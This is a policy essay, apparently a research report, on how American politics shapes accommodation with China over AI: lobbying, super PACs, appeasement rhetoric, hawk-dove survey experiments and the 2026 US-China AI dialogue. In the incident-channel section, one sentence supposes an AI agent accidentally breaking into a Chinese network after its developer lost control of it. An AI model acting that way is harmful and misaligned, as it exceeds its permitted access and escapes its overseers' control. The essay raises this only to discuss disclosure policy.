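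In the spring of 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws argued that differing state rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from that year's budget bill. The argument then moved into election campaigns. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money.

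The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which would make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In November 2025 the committee's leaders said that such state laws would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. That month an affiliated group, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national standard to replace state laws.

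Anthropic funded the other side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards but also wants strong export controls on AI chips. The candidates it backs are therefore likely to be more open than most to AI regulation and less open to selling chips to China, so even the money spent against the racing argument does not go to candidates who fully support accommodation.

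If the racing argument against a safety rule is that it slows American companies and not Chinese ones, a limit that binds both countries would meet the objection. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, backed Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace AI development, so OpenAI's 2025 submission is an incomplete guide to what it would now accept. But a campaign built on the claim that any delay helps China makes it harder for lawmakers to tolerate rough parity later. It also lets them object to a negotiated limit by saying that China will break it and leave American companies behind. The effect on a member of Congress facing a primary is much the same whether the donors believe all this or mostly want fewer rules.

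### Where lobbying changed the outcome

Nvidia mostly won when Trump was already inclined to agree, and access to him did not guarantee success. In April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. On 9 April Connecticut Public (2025) carried an NPR report that the White House had paused planned curbs on the H20 after the dinner, following Nvidia's promise of new investment in American data centres. The government told Nvidia that same day that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, as the company disclosed the following week.

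By July the administration had changed its mind, and S&P Global reported that Nvidia had received assurances that it would get its licences. Huang had lobbied hard in between, but Beijing's control of rare-earth magnets may have helped Nvidia more. Lutnick said publicly that the H20 decision was part of a trade deal over Chinese magnets, and Washington had also just lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed in May. Huang's arguments probably helped make the H20 the concession that Trump chose.

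The same goes for the GAIN AI Act, which the White House also lobbied against. Microsoft and Amazon lost that fight, so money and size alone cannot explain the result. Nvidia has done worse where senior officials resisted. Trump once suggested he might allow a weaker version of the Blackwell chip, but important cabinet members opposed the idea, and he later said he wanted to keep Blackwell out of China. The lobbying of September 2026 also failed to keep the chip bills out of the defence package. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) connects this change to the Megaspeed affair.

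The industry also got part of what it wanted on domestic regulation from a sympathetic president after the Senate refused. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously, but in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

Lobbying may have affected enforcement without the president's agreement. Moore, citing Axios, writes that Trump approved action three times in 2026 to stop the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips, and that Lutnick held it up each time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the list of companies that need a licence to receive advanced chips, but that Commerce "has the pen". No published evidence shows that Nvidia asked for the delay, and Lutnick dismissed as "fake news" a later CBS report that he had blocked scrutiny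 of suspected smugglers. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, still accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

If the reports are right, a company in daily contact with one department can gain more from a decision that is never carried out than from trying to change the president's mind. Companies could treat a guardrail agreement the same way. Officials would have to write its technical rules, approve exceptions and decide which suspected breaches to pursue, and the firms they regulated would keep lobbying them long after the president had turned to other issues.

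## How the charge of appeasement constrains politicians

A president who ignored every lobbyist would still have to consider what his rivals would say about a concession to China. Appeasement means making concessions to an aggressor in the hope of avoiding a fight, and the word has been an insult since Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. Politicians can make the accusation without using the word, by saying that the president gave something away or let Beijing push him around, and he may lose support even if the policy was sound.

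### Why the blame is lopsided

A concession that goes wrong tends to leave evidence. In August 2026, Talking Points Memo recounts, Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module in a new Russian cruise missile. The find embarrassed Nvidia even though Washington had made Russia no concession on such parts and the company said they had reached the country through resellers. If investigators traced a Chinese weapon's software to licensed H200s, every official who had backed the sales would have to answer for it. A crisis that a concession prevented would leave no evidence, so the people who had made the concession could only say that things might have been worse.

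Harm from tough policies toward China is harder to blame on anyone. If export controls have helped Huawei, as Nvidia argues, nobody can say how much of Huawei's growth resulted from a particular vote. If pressure on China led to a clash at sea, the politicians who had called for that pressure could blame Beijing.

Voters also judge a candidate's character by the policies he supports. They can't know which crises a president will face, so they look for signs of how he would behave in one. Friedman (2022), in *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, examined three decades of American election surveys and found that people consistently saw candidates who seemed likely to raise defence spending as stronger leaders, though most did not want it raised. He then ran an experiment in which he gave invented candidates positions drawn at random from a list of 52. On every issue, hawkish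 positions made a candidate look stronger, but participants showed no consistent preference for the hawkish policies themselves.

In 1960, fewer than a quarter of Americans wanted more defence spending, but John F. Kennedy promised a military build-up anyway. Friedman's archival research shows that Kennedy's advisers expected the promise to make him look vigorous and Richard Nixon complacent. The same tendency to favour candidates who look vigorous could explain how a public that mostly prefers cooperation with China might still reward a politician for attacking it.

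The experts who advise politicians feel some of this pressure too. For *Under Pressure* (2024), Cerny and Truex surveyed 495 people affiliated with American think tanks and research organisations in 2023, and later interviewed 55 members of the foreign policy community. In the survey, 21.8 percent said that they or their colleagues had experienced social pressure to express certain views on China, usually hawkish ones. Some interviewees described putting moderate advice in the language of threat to make it more persuasive, and one called the result "hawkflation".

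Cerny and Truex also asked half the respondents to enter their names, to see whether people would sound tougher when they were not anonymous. Respondents overall did not sound tougher, but those who had reported pressure did. Only 6.3 percent of the people contacted completed the survey, and nearly three quarters of them leaned Democratic, so the figures may not represent the whole profession. Most respondents reported no pressure, and their views on policy varied widely. The pressure probably matters most for people who hope for a government job, because a future president will choose China advisers from among them.

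### From "rolled over" to "selling out"

Donald Trump started a trade war with China, but his tariffs and harsh language did not protect him from the charge of appeasement in the 2020 election campaign. In April Joe Biden's campaign ran a television advert attacking Trump's early praise for Beijing's response to the coronavirus. It said that "Trump rolled over for the Chinese. He took their word for it." Nobody has shown that the advert changed many votes. In July Antony Blinken, later Biden's secretary of state, told the Hudson Institute, a hawkish think tank, that Trump had left China stronger and the United States weaker. The Nation's *Biden's China Problem* likens the campaign's approach to Kennedy's in 1960, when he accused Nixon of being soft on the Soviet Union.

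Chip sales gave Trump's critics something more concrete to attack. Some questioned the administration's judgement. Raja Krishnamoorthi called the H200 decision a strategic error, and Dario Amodei compared chip exports to arming North Korea. Elizabeth Warren questioned the administration's motives, telling the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that Jensen Huang and his friends in the administration "stand to make a lot of money from selling out", according to Hendrix's transcript.

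Republican hawks have chosen their targets more carefully. Tim Scott told the same hearing that it was "deeply disturbing" for anyone to place profit ahead of national security, and that "losing this race is not an option". He directed his warnings at Huang and companies, and promised in general terms to find out who had known what. Tom Cotton wrote in November that he had "warned the administration from the start" about China getting chips through smuggling and remote access. That lets him claim to have been right without accusing Trump of weakness.

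Few of these critics use the word "appeasement". Appeasement means giving way out of fear or a misplaced hope for peace, whereas selling out means doing so for money. A president's reputation for toughness is a good answer to a charge of appeasement, but it doesn't particularly help against a charge of selling out.

Supporters of chip sales make a version of the appeasement charge against China hawks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that keeping the company out of China would surrender the market to its Chinese rivals.

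### Accusing the hawks of disloyalty

Republicans who want tighter controls face a different accusation, that they are working against Trump. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, Axios reported that the bill had angered Trump's base, which thought it undermined his authority. Laura Loomer, an activist close to the MAGA movement, joined David Sacks in opposing it. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican on the committee, said opponents had called the bill both "anti Trump" and "pro China", although its purpose was to keep chips from China.

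Davidson answered that the bill carried out Trump's own plan for American companies to lead in AI. He also blamed the attacks on "influencers at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists", in effect accusing the bill's critics of disloyalty in return. Mast said members should want to know "what the AI arms dealers want to sell to our adversaries".

The charge of disloyalty did not stop the bill in committee, where nearly every Republican voted for it. The charge may have worked better on party leaders, who had helped remove a chip provision from the defence bill a month earlier. But it only helps a Republican president. A Democratic president who sold chips to China would face accusations of weakness from both parties and could not expect Loomer to call his critics disloyal.

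### Do hawks pay less for making peace?

Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist before he went to China in 1972. Political scientists have since asked whether hawks can make peace with less political damage at home than doves, who prefer diplomacy and compromise. The main reason to think so is that a president knows more about foreign rivals than voters do. When a dove recommends a deal, voters can't tell whether the deal is good or the president simply likes deals. A hawk would normally prefer to avoid a deal, so his support is better evidence that the deal is good.

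Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, modelled the risk of cooperating with a distrusted adversary. In the model, two states learn over two periods whether cooperation is possible. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, explains that Schultz also saw an electoral benefit for hawks who negotiate. A leader from a hawkish party moves towards the centre by negotiating, which the median voter may welcome, while a dove who negotiates can look more extreme.

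Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea with survey experiments and concluded that hawks are better placed to begin a rapprochement. According to their earlier account of the work (Mattes and Weeks 2018), they gave a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens a story about a president in 2027 and a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic. They randomly varied the president's reputation (hawkish or dovish) and party (Republican or Democrat). In half the stories he withdrew troops and cancelled exercises, and in the other half he changed nothing.

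Withdrawing troops raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. Respondents were more confident that the policy served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they saw him as more moderate. Mattes and Weeks then told them how China had reacted. If China took advantage, both presidents lost support, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded in kind, the hawk gained approval, but respondents still penalized the dove.

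Blair and Schwartz (2021), in *The Gendered Peace Premium*, repeated the test with 2,141 American adults in October 2020 and July 2021, again using China and the Arctic. Doves were 12.8 points worse off than hawks, a little over half the earlier gap. After respondents learned that China had withdrawn its forces too, the gap narrowed to 3.9 points. Among those who had passed an attention check, it was 7.2 points.

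The president's party mattered much less than his reputation. Blair and Schwartz found no clear overall advantage for Republicans, either in this experiment or in another with 892 people that left out the president's reputation. Mattes and Weeks had not found one either, though the penalty for being a dove was larger for Democratic presidents than for Republicans.

Blair and Schwartz mainly asked whether the public penalises women more than men for making peace. In the smaller experiment, a female president lost 11.6 points more than a male one for a conciliatory policy, but the gap disappeared once the policy succeeded. When respondents knew whether the president was a hawk or a dove, only those from the other party penalised women more. A woman who wanted to accommodate China might therefore benefit even more than a man from already having a hawkish record.

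These experiments are good evidence that reputation affects voters' first reactions. They are weaker evidence about a real political fight, because respondents read only a short scenario in which nobody accused the president of weakness. In Washington, his opponents would make that accusation within hours, and many voters would follow their party's lead. Withdrawing troops is also a simpler gesture than licensing chips or agreeing on tests for AI models.

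### What doves paid for arms control

The Senate offers evidence from real politics. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that a dove can get an arms control treaty through, but must pay more for it. They start with a simple formula for what each American politician wants:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of its resources that the United States spends on its military, and f is the rival's share. The first part of the formula is what remains for other uses. The second is the American share of whatever the two countries are contesting, and g is how much the politician cares about it. Hawks have a larger g.

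Suppose the rival spends 10 percent of its resources on its military and the United States spends 15 percent. A politician with g = 0.4 would want to cut American spending to 10 percent even if the rival cut nothing, while one with g = 0.9 would want to raise it to 20 percent. The first politician might sign a treaty that he knew the rival would break, because he wants the cuts anyway. Senators who know less than he does therefore have good reason to doubt his assurances.

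A dovish president can reassure senators about a treaty by winning over a well-informed colleague who is more hawkish than they are. That colleague will want something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call the extra concessions a dove has to make the "ratification premium." The other senators may trust the endorsement even if they know the president made concessions to get it, because a hawk would have demanded more to support an unsafe treaty.

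Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. In 1972 the Senate approved Nixon's treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2. His administration promised the military new submarines and bombers, but Henry Kissinger later said these were things it was "determined to do anyway". Jimmy Carter had a much harder time with SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Henry Jackson, a hawkish senator from Carter's own party, compared it to Munich. Another Democrat, Sam Nunn, wanted defence spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, while Carter had asked for 3 percent. Carter eventually offered about 4 percent, but he withdrew the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

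The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia unanimously. Barack Obama's New START had similar limits, but the Senate approved it by only 71 votes to 26 in 2010, after he had promised $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons. Jon Kyl, the Republican Obama had courted most, withdrew his support anyway, and Obama had to find another endorser, Bob Corker.

Two pairs of treaties are not enough to settle the matter. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, before New START, and the treaty included new inspection rules for senators to examine. Kreps and colleagues also acknowledge that a sincere hawk and a senator who merely wants to deny the president a victory would behave the same way. The second motive may explain why the president's party seems to matter in the Senate but makes little difference in the survey experiments.

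### Whether a hawk's advantage would apply to AI

A Democratic president who wanted an AI agreement would probably have to offer hawks such a premium, perhaps more money for military AI or tighter controls on chipmaking machines. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered. Beijing might well object to new chip controls, since it has already denounced the chip bills, so a concession that won over a hawkish senator could lose China's support for the agreement. Kreps and colleagues leave that possibility out of their model, but they expect polarisation to push Democratic presidents towards executive agreements instead of treaties.

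A Republican would have more room to accommodate China if people believed he was a hawk. It is unclear whether Trump is seen as one. When he was preparing to meet North Korea's leader in 2018, Mattes and Weeks thought his reputation might help him at home, but Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were sceptical. His threats and tariffs suggest a hawk, but he has also spent years presenting himself as a dealmaker on China, so a deal with Xi would not be out of character.

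Trump's ties to Nvidia further weaken the advantage that a hawk has in making concessions. A hawk's concession persuades people because he seems to have no reason to make it except the national interest, so it is much less convincing if they think that he or his friends gain from it. Nvidia helped pay for the White House ballroom, and Talking Points Memo's *Trump Says He Promised Nvidia's Board That the US Government Would Not Investigate Jensen Huang* (2026) describes him as overruling his own government for a friend. *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 1 December Trump said "we have to let him get back to business" and played down curbs on Blackwell exports.

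None of this proves that Trump allowed the sales for Nvidia's benefit. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips through Megaspeed, and the Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". But Warren's accusation can be believable without a conviction. No experiment has tested how a company's profits affect a hawk's credibility, so the size of the damage is a guess. The damage should be smaller for a guardrail agreement without chip sales, because no company would gain so obviously from it.

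Beijing also has reason to care about an American president's reputation. Goldfien studied the peace between Egypt and Israel, in which Anwar Sadat thought Menachem Begin's hawkish record would help him persuade Israelis to give up land. Sadat faced no real elections, so he could make bold offers without a hawkish record of his own. Goldfien suggests that ending the rivalry with China may take both a fairly hawkish Western leader and a dovish one in Beijing, so a hawkish American president might still find no partner.

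### The case for the accusation

Hawks can reasonably argue that the fear of looking weak protects the country from bad bargains. A president who often backs down may invite more demands. In the treaty model, senators are right to distrust a president who is too eager for an agreement, and a hawk's scrutiny helps them tell safe treaties from unsafe ones.

Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that doves who face a hawkish opposition have more leverage abroad. A foreign rival would rather deal with a dove in future, so it has a reason to offer concessions that help him stay in office. On that view, Republican attacks on a Democratic president could lead Beijing to offer him better terms.

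The accusation is a crude check on bad bargains, though, because it can hurt a politician before anyone knows whether a bargain is bad. In the experiment by Mattes and Weeks and in its replications, respondents still penalized doves after reading that China had cooperated. An AI guardrail might never produce such clear good news. If it worked, it would mainly prevent accidents, and a president might not be able to point to any it had prevented before the next election.

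## How Washington received the 2026 AI talks with China

In 2026 Trump and Xi set up government talks on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. This is the closest test so far of how much accommodation American politics will tolerate, though it tests only the mildest kind. So far the talks seem to have met much less resistance than chip sales have.

### What the two governments agreed

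Washington gave AI little attention when Trump visited Beijing in May. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists Boeing aircraft, farm goods and new boards for trade and investment but does not mention AI.

Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of that summit. Both promised "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Liu writes that Washington wanted managed trade, with enough calm to do business, while Beijing wanted managed competition, kept within "proper limits", and respect for what it calls its core interests, above all Taiwan. She expected the new Board of Trade to leave AI and advanced chips aside because it deals with non-sensitive goods.

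China and the United States nevertheless held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade consultations in the United States, shortly before Xi's state visit in late September, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel in the pre-summit meetings.

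Both governments announced the results as the visit ended. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match on substance. Both provide for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while Beijing said it would be in November. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and it called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese statement still used "AI", including in its name for the talks, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

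Neither government has explained what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear what each would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident. Warning Beijing quickly might stop it from treating the intrusion as an attack, but the warning would also reveal what the agent could do and how its developer had lost control of it. Officials will have to decide how much to disclose, and hawks could reasonably want a say in that.

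The September summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Campbell and Sullivan wanted channels of this kind in 2019.

Beijing tied the AI talks to its wider aims. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman called such exchanges integral to the "strategic stability" agreed in May. He also said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide. If Liu is right about what Beijing means by stability, the talks may be riskier than they appear, because China could suspend them whenever Washington displeased it over Taiwan.

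### What followed in November

Bessent described the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Exchanging testing methods is more substantial than exchanging general views on risk, but it would still leave each government free to release any model it liked.

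It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions no such session in the official Chinese account of their meeting. The Board of Trade, by contrast, held its first meeting by video on 13 November and planned another for a working group on agriculture, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

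The two leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum".

The next day Bessent went further, calling it a major achievement that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. In it, Xi says that AI must always remain under human control and that the two countries should coordinate against its risks, but it reports no agreement about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of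 military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

A rule that a human must approve a major strike would barely constrain the Pentagon if commanders already intended to keep that control. It would constrain more if one side came to think that waiting for a person made its forces too slow. The two governments would then need to define a "major" operation and how much a human had to do. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision, but perhaps less than Xi or Trump intended.

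Trump's opposition to regulation at home creates another difficulty. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, he also said he opposed strong regulations to control and suppress the technology and would not allow them. Guardrails for private companies require either a law or voluntary promises from the companies. Trump could agree with Xi that companies should test powerful models before release and still refuse to make American companies do it. Beijing would then have good reason to doubt that he could carry out the agreement, even if nobody in Congress objected.

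### Support, suspicion and claims of leadership

Both parties had senators who were open to AI talks with China. In May, James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, were open to them, while Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was wary. Three senators are too small a sample to show how common either view was in the Senate.

Kim was open to talks, but he was also among the Democrats who pressed Trump during Xi's September visit. Democrats can, without contradiction, favour contact with Beijing and accuse Trump of getting too little from it.

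The administration defended the talks mainly as something a country in the lead could safely do. Bessent said in New York that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. After Shenzhen, he argued that American companies needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, also paired talks with a claim of American leadership. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing that lead. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

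This language makes the talks easier to defend against a charge of weakness, since nobody in the administration says that parity is acceptable. But officials have told voters that safety depends on staying ahead, so they would find it hard to defend a later agreement that slowed American companies, even if it slowed Chinese companies equally.

AI companies made the talks somewhat easier to defend politically. Shortly before the September summit, OpenAI called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing threats and vulnerabilities. Sam Altman and other technology executives then attended the state dinner for Xi. An incident channel suits a company that fears accidents but wants to keep building, because it does not require the company to stop.

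The main objection to the talks is that they give China time. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan says Xi wanted to drag things out and keep talking, and succeeded. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks China gained strategic space and an easing of the technology embargo, while the United States gained nothing strategically. A former Chinese foreign ministry official said Beijing had learned to fulfil its promises step by step instead of all at once. Hawks who think Chinese chipmakers mainly need time to catch up have reason to distrust talks that produce little except meetings.

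But the delay also gives American companies time, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Talks help Beijing catch up only if Washington relaxes its controls to keep the talks going. In November, the Commerce Department instead announced tighter controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and they took effect on the day the leaders met. The administration was also considering a rule to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models.

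AsiaOne connects the November restrictions to the scandal that had just forced out Jensen Huang. That is a more likely cause than an effort to win over hawks, though the restrictions resemble the concessions that Carter and Obama made to hawks for their arms control treaties. Whatever the cause, the restrictions made it harder to accuse Trump of trading chips for the talks.

### Why chip sales met more resistance

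Chip sales gave Congress a more definite target than the talks do. A licence specifies a buyer and a quantity, so members can write a law forbidding the sale, whereas the dates and participants of the talks are barely public. Congress could still hold hearings or refuse to fund the talks, as it has done with NASA's cooperation with China.

| | AI talks | Chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| What Washington gives | Meetings, warnings about incidents, perhaps testing methods | Licensed H200 chips |
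| Who profits | No company directly | Nvidia and AMD |
| Response in Congress | Two senators open to talks and one wary in May | Three bills agreed for the defence package, published licence records, a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive |
| Whom a Republican critic can blame | Mainly Trump and Bessent | Nvidia and the Commerce Department |

AsiaOne reports that pressure on Beijing was building in both parties during the week of the Shenzhen summit, citing a House committee report that called for limits on investment in China's aerospace sector and a senator's bill to revoke China's normal trade status. Neither was aimed at the AI talks. Congress could still end the talks indirectly, because revoking normal trade status would raise tariffs on Chinese goods, and Beijing might well suspend the dialogue in response.

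The difference in resistance may partly reflect inattention to the talks, so it is an imperfect measure of what politicians will tolerate. The chip dispute has run since 2022, while the September agreement was barely two months old when the leaders met in Shenzhen. The Huang affair also drew attention to Nvidia just as members of Congress might otherwise have looked more closely at the summit.

### Small concessions or deference to Trump

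Perhaps politicians accept the talks because Washington gives up so little in them. It can attend every session, report an occasional accident and continue to restrict chip exports. If so, resistance should grow as the commitments become more demanding, whichever party holds the White House.

Republicans may instead be deferring to Trump. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying the dialogue began "at President Trump's direction". Republicans who dislike chip sales can attack Huang or Howard Lutnick rather than the president, as Tim Scott largely did. But criticising the talks means criticising something Trump did himself, with a man he calls his friend. If deference explains why Republicans have been quiet, they would immediately attack the same talks under a Democratic president.

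The chip dispute supports the explanation that small concessions are easier to accept. Trump approved the H200 sales, yet nearly every Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted for a bill to restrict them. If deference to Trump were enough to silence objections to anything he did with China, Republicans should have deferred to him on chips too. But chip sales and talks also differ in who profits, and committee members could vote for the bill without denouncing a summit with Xi.

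Democrats are a useful comparison because they have no reason to defer to Trump. If they attack chip sales much harder than talks, as Kim's position hints they might, the size of the concession probably explains part of the difference. But their behaviour cannot show how Republicans would react under a Democratic president. The Republican reaction to the Biden administration's 2024 meeting with Chinese officials in Geneva would be one example, although AI was a smaller political issue then.

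A survey experiment could better separate Republican voters' reactions to a concession from their reactions to the president who makes it. Researchers would describe an AI agreement to these voters, randomly varying whether Trump or a Democrat negotiated it and whether it included only talks or also a binding limit on American companies. Suppose 75 percent supported talks under Trump. If support fell to 70 percent for talks under a Democrat but to 40 percent when Trump added a binding limit, voters would be reacting mainly to the concession. The reverse pattern would mean they were reacting mainly to the president. The May poll of Republican voters on an AI agreement named only Trump, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

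For members of Congress, votes would be better evidence than surveys. An amendment to deny funding for the dialogue would make Republicans choose between supporting Trump and acting on their suspicion of Beijing. If the same amendment came up under a Democratic president, with the talks unchanged, and many Republicans switched their votes, that would be strong evidence that they had deferred to Trump.

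Trump's next meeting with Xi, expected at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, could also help show why some hawks tolerated the talks. The two leaders could use it to define the minimum guardrails they left open in Shenzhen. If they agreed on a rule that delayed the release of American models and those hawks attacked it, that would suggest they had accepted the talks because the United States gave up so little. If they stayed quiet, deference to Trump would look more likely, provided the rule was strict enough that they would otherwise have objected.

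## Which coalitions could support managed competition

Trump's AI talks with Beijing have needed little help from Congress, because a president can hold talks on his own. To keep them going through a crisis, or to add guardrails that bind American companies, he would need allies willing to accept political damage. Those allies might come from five groups. How much each group could help depends on what exactly its members agree on, whether they control votes or can only speak in support, and whether they have support in both parties.

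Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026), so a coalition that works through Republican committee chairs will lose much of its power within weeks. One that works through Trump has another two years.

### Deal-making Republicans and chip sellers

The people who run Trump's China policy want calm relations and trade. According to MeriTalk, Scott Bessent told The Wall Street Journal in April 2026 that the aim was to stabilise relations with China while advancing American interests. Nvidia and AMD are lobbying to sell chips in China, a goal that fits easily with that policy.

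This group agrees about commerce but about very little that would limit AI. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, defends chip sales as a way to stay ahead. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports his warning that overregulation could cause the United States to lose its lead, which he put at six to nine months. Someone worried about losing such a small lead is unlikely to accept parity, and would probably also resist a guardrail that made American companies wait, even if Chinese companies promised to wait too.

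The group has the presidency but few votes in Congress. Only two members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted against the AI OVERWATCH Act. But to protect a particular sale, Trump needs only a third of one chamber to uphold his veto, and Republicans will still hold that many seats after their midterm losses.

Few Democrats support managed competition with China on AI, and many Republicans are uneasy about it. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, said before the May summit that China had "been caught red handed". He was referring to distillation, in which a company queries a rival's model many thousands of times and uses the answers to build a cheaper imitation. According to MeriTalk, Tillis expected the American lead to shrink unless Washington held China accountable.

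### Narrow talks with tight controls

Chris McGuire, who would ban all AI chip exports to China, also thinks Washington can usefully talk to Beijing about AI. He worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and on AI policy towards China in Biden's. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that neither country wants terrorists to build a biological weapon with an AI model. But he thinks that Beijing worries more about falling further behind, and that it treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. At the only earlier round of talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

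McGuire would therefore limit the talks to safety and refuse to discuss export controls, while tightening those controls. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States. China can still buy some American chips legally, rent others abroad, smuggle them, or make its own with American tools. He thinks closing those routes could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. China would then have reason to fear American models and would think even modest limits on them worth bargaining for. He also expects that China would keep such a bargain, because America's better models would help catch cheating.

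In the plan's last step, Washington offers Beijing a limit on American AI. Senators who gladly vote for tighter chip controls have not agreed to such a limit, and Sacks presumably never would. The plan's supporters could therefore stay together through years of talks and controls but split over this step, just as the plan began to work.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) make a smaller proposal in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary. They propose regular meetings between US and Chinese government experts on how to test AI models for a few specific dangers: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Neither side's precautions would depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander take this idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

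Their model is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it, because each already thought the policy wise. McGuire considers the statement an exception and doubts that either government would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. If Beijing confirmed Bessent's claim that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military operations, that would weaken McGuire's argument somewhat, depending on what the promise required.

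MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for treating the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. This is a little unfair, since he advised Trump not to seek an agreement in Beijing, only to create the conditions for one later. They disagree more deeply about the purpose of the controls. McGuire wants the controls to change what Beijing hopes to get from the talks, while MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the talks well away from the controls and object to using safety discussions to hold back Chinese models. They would also leave out any pressure on China to abandon its open models, as well as Chinese access to the best American models, an idea that an analyst they quote calls "politically radioactive".

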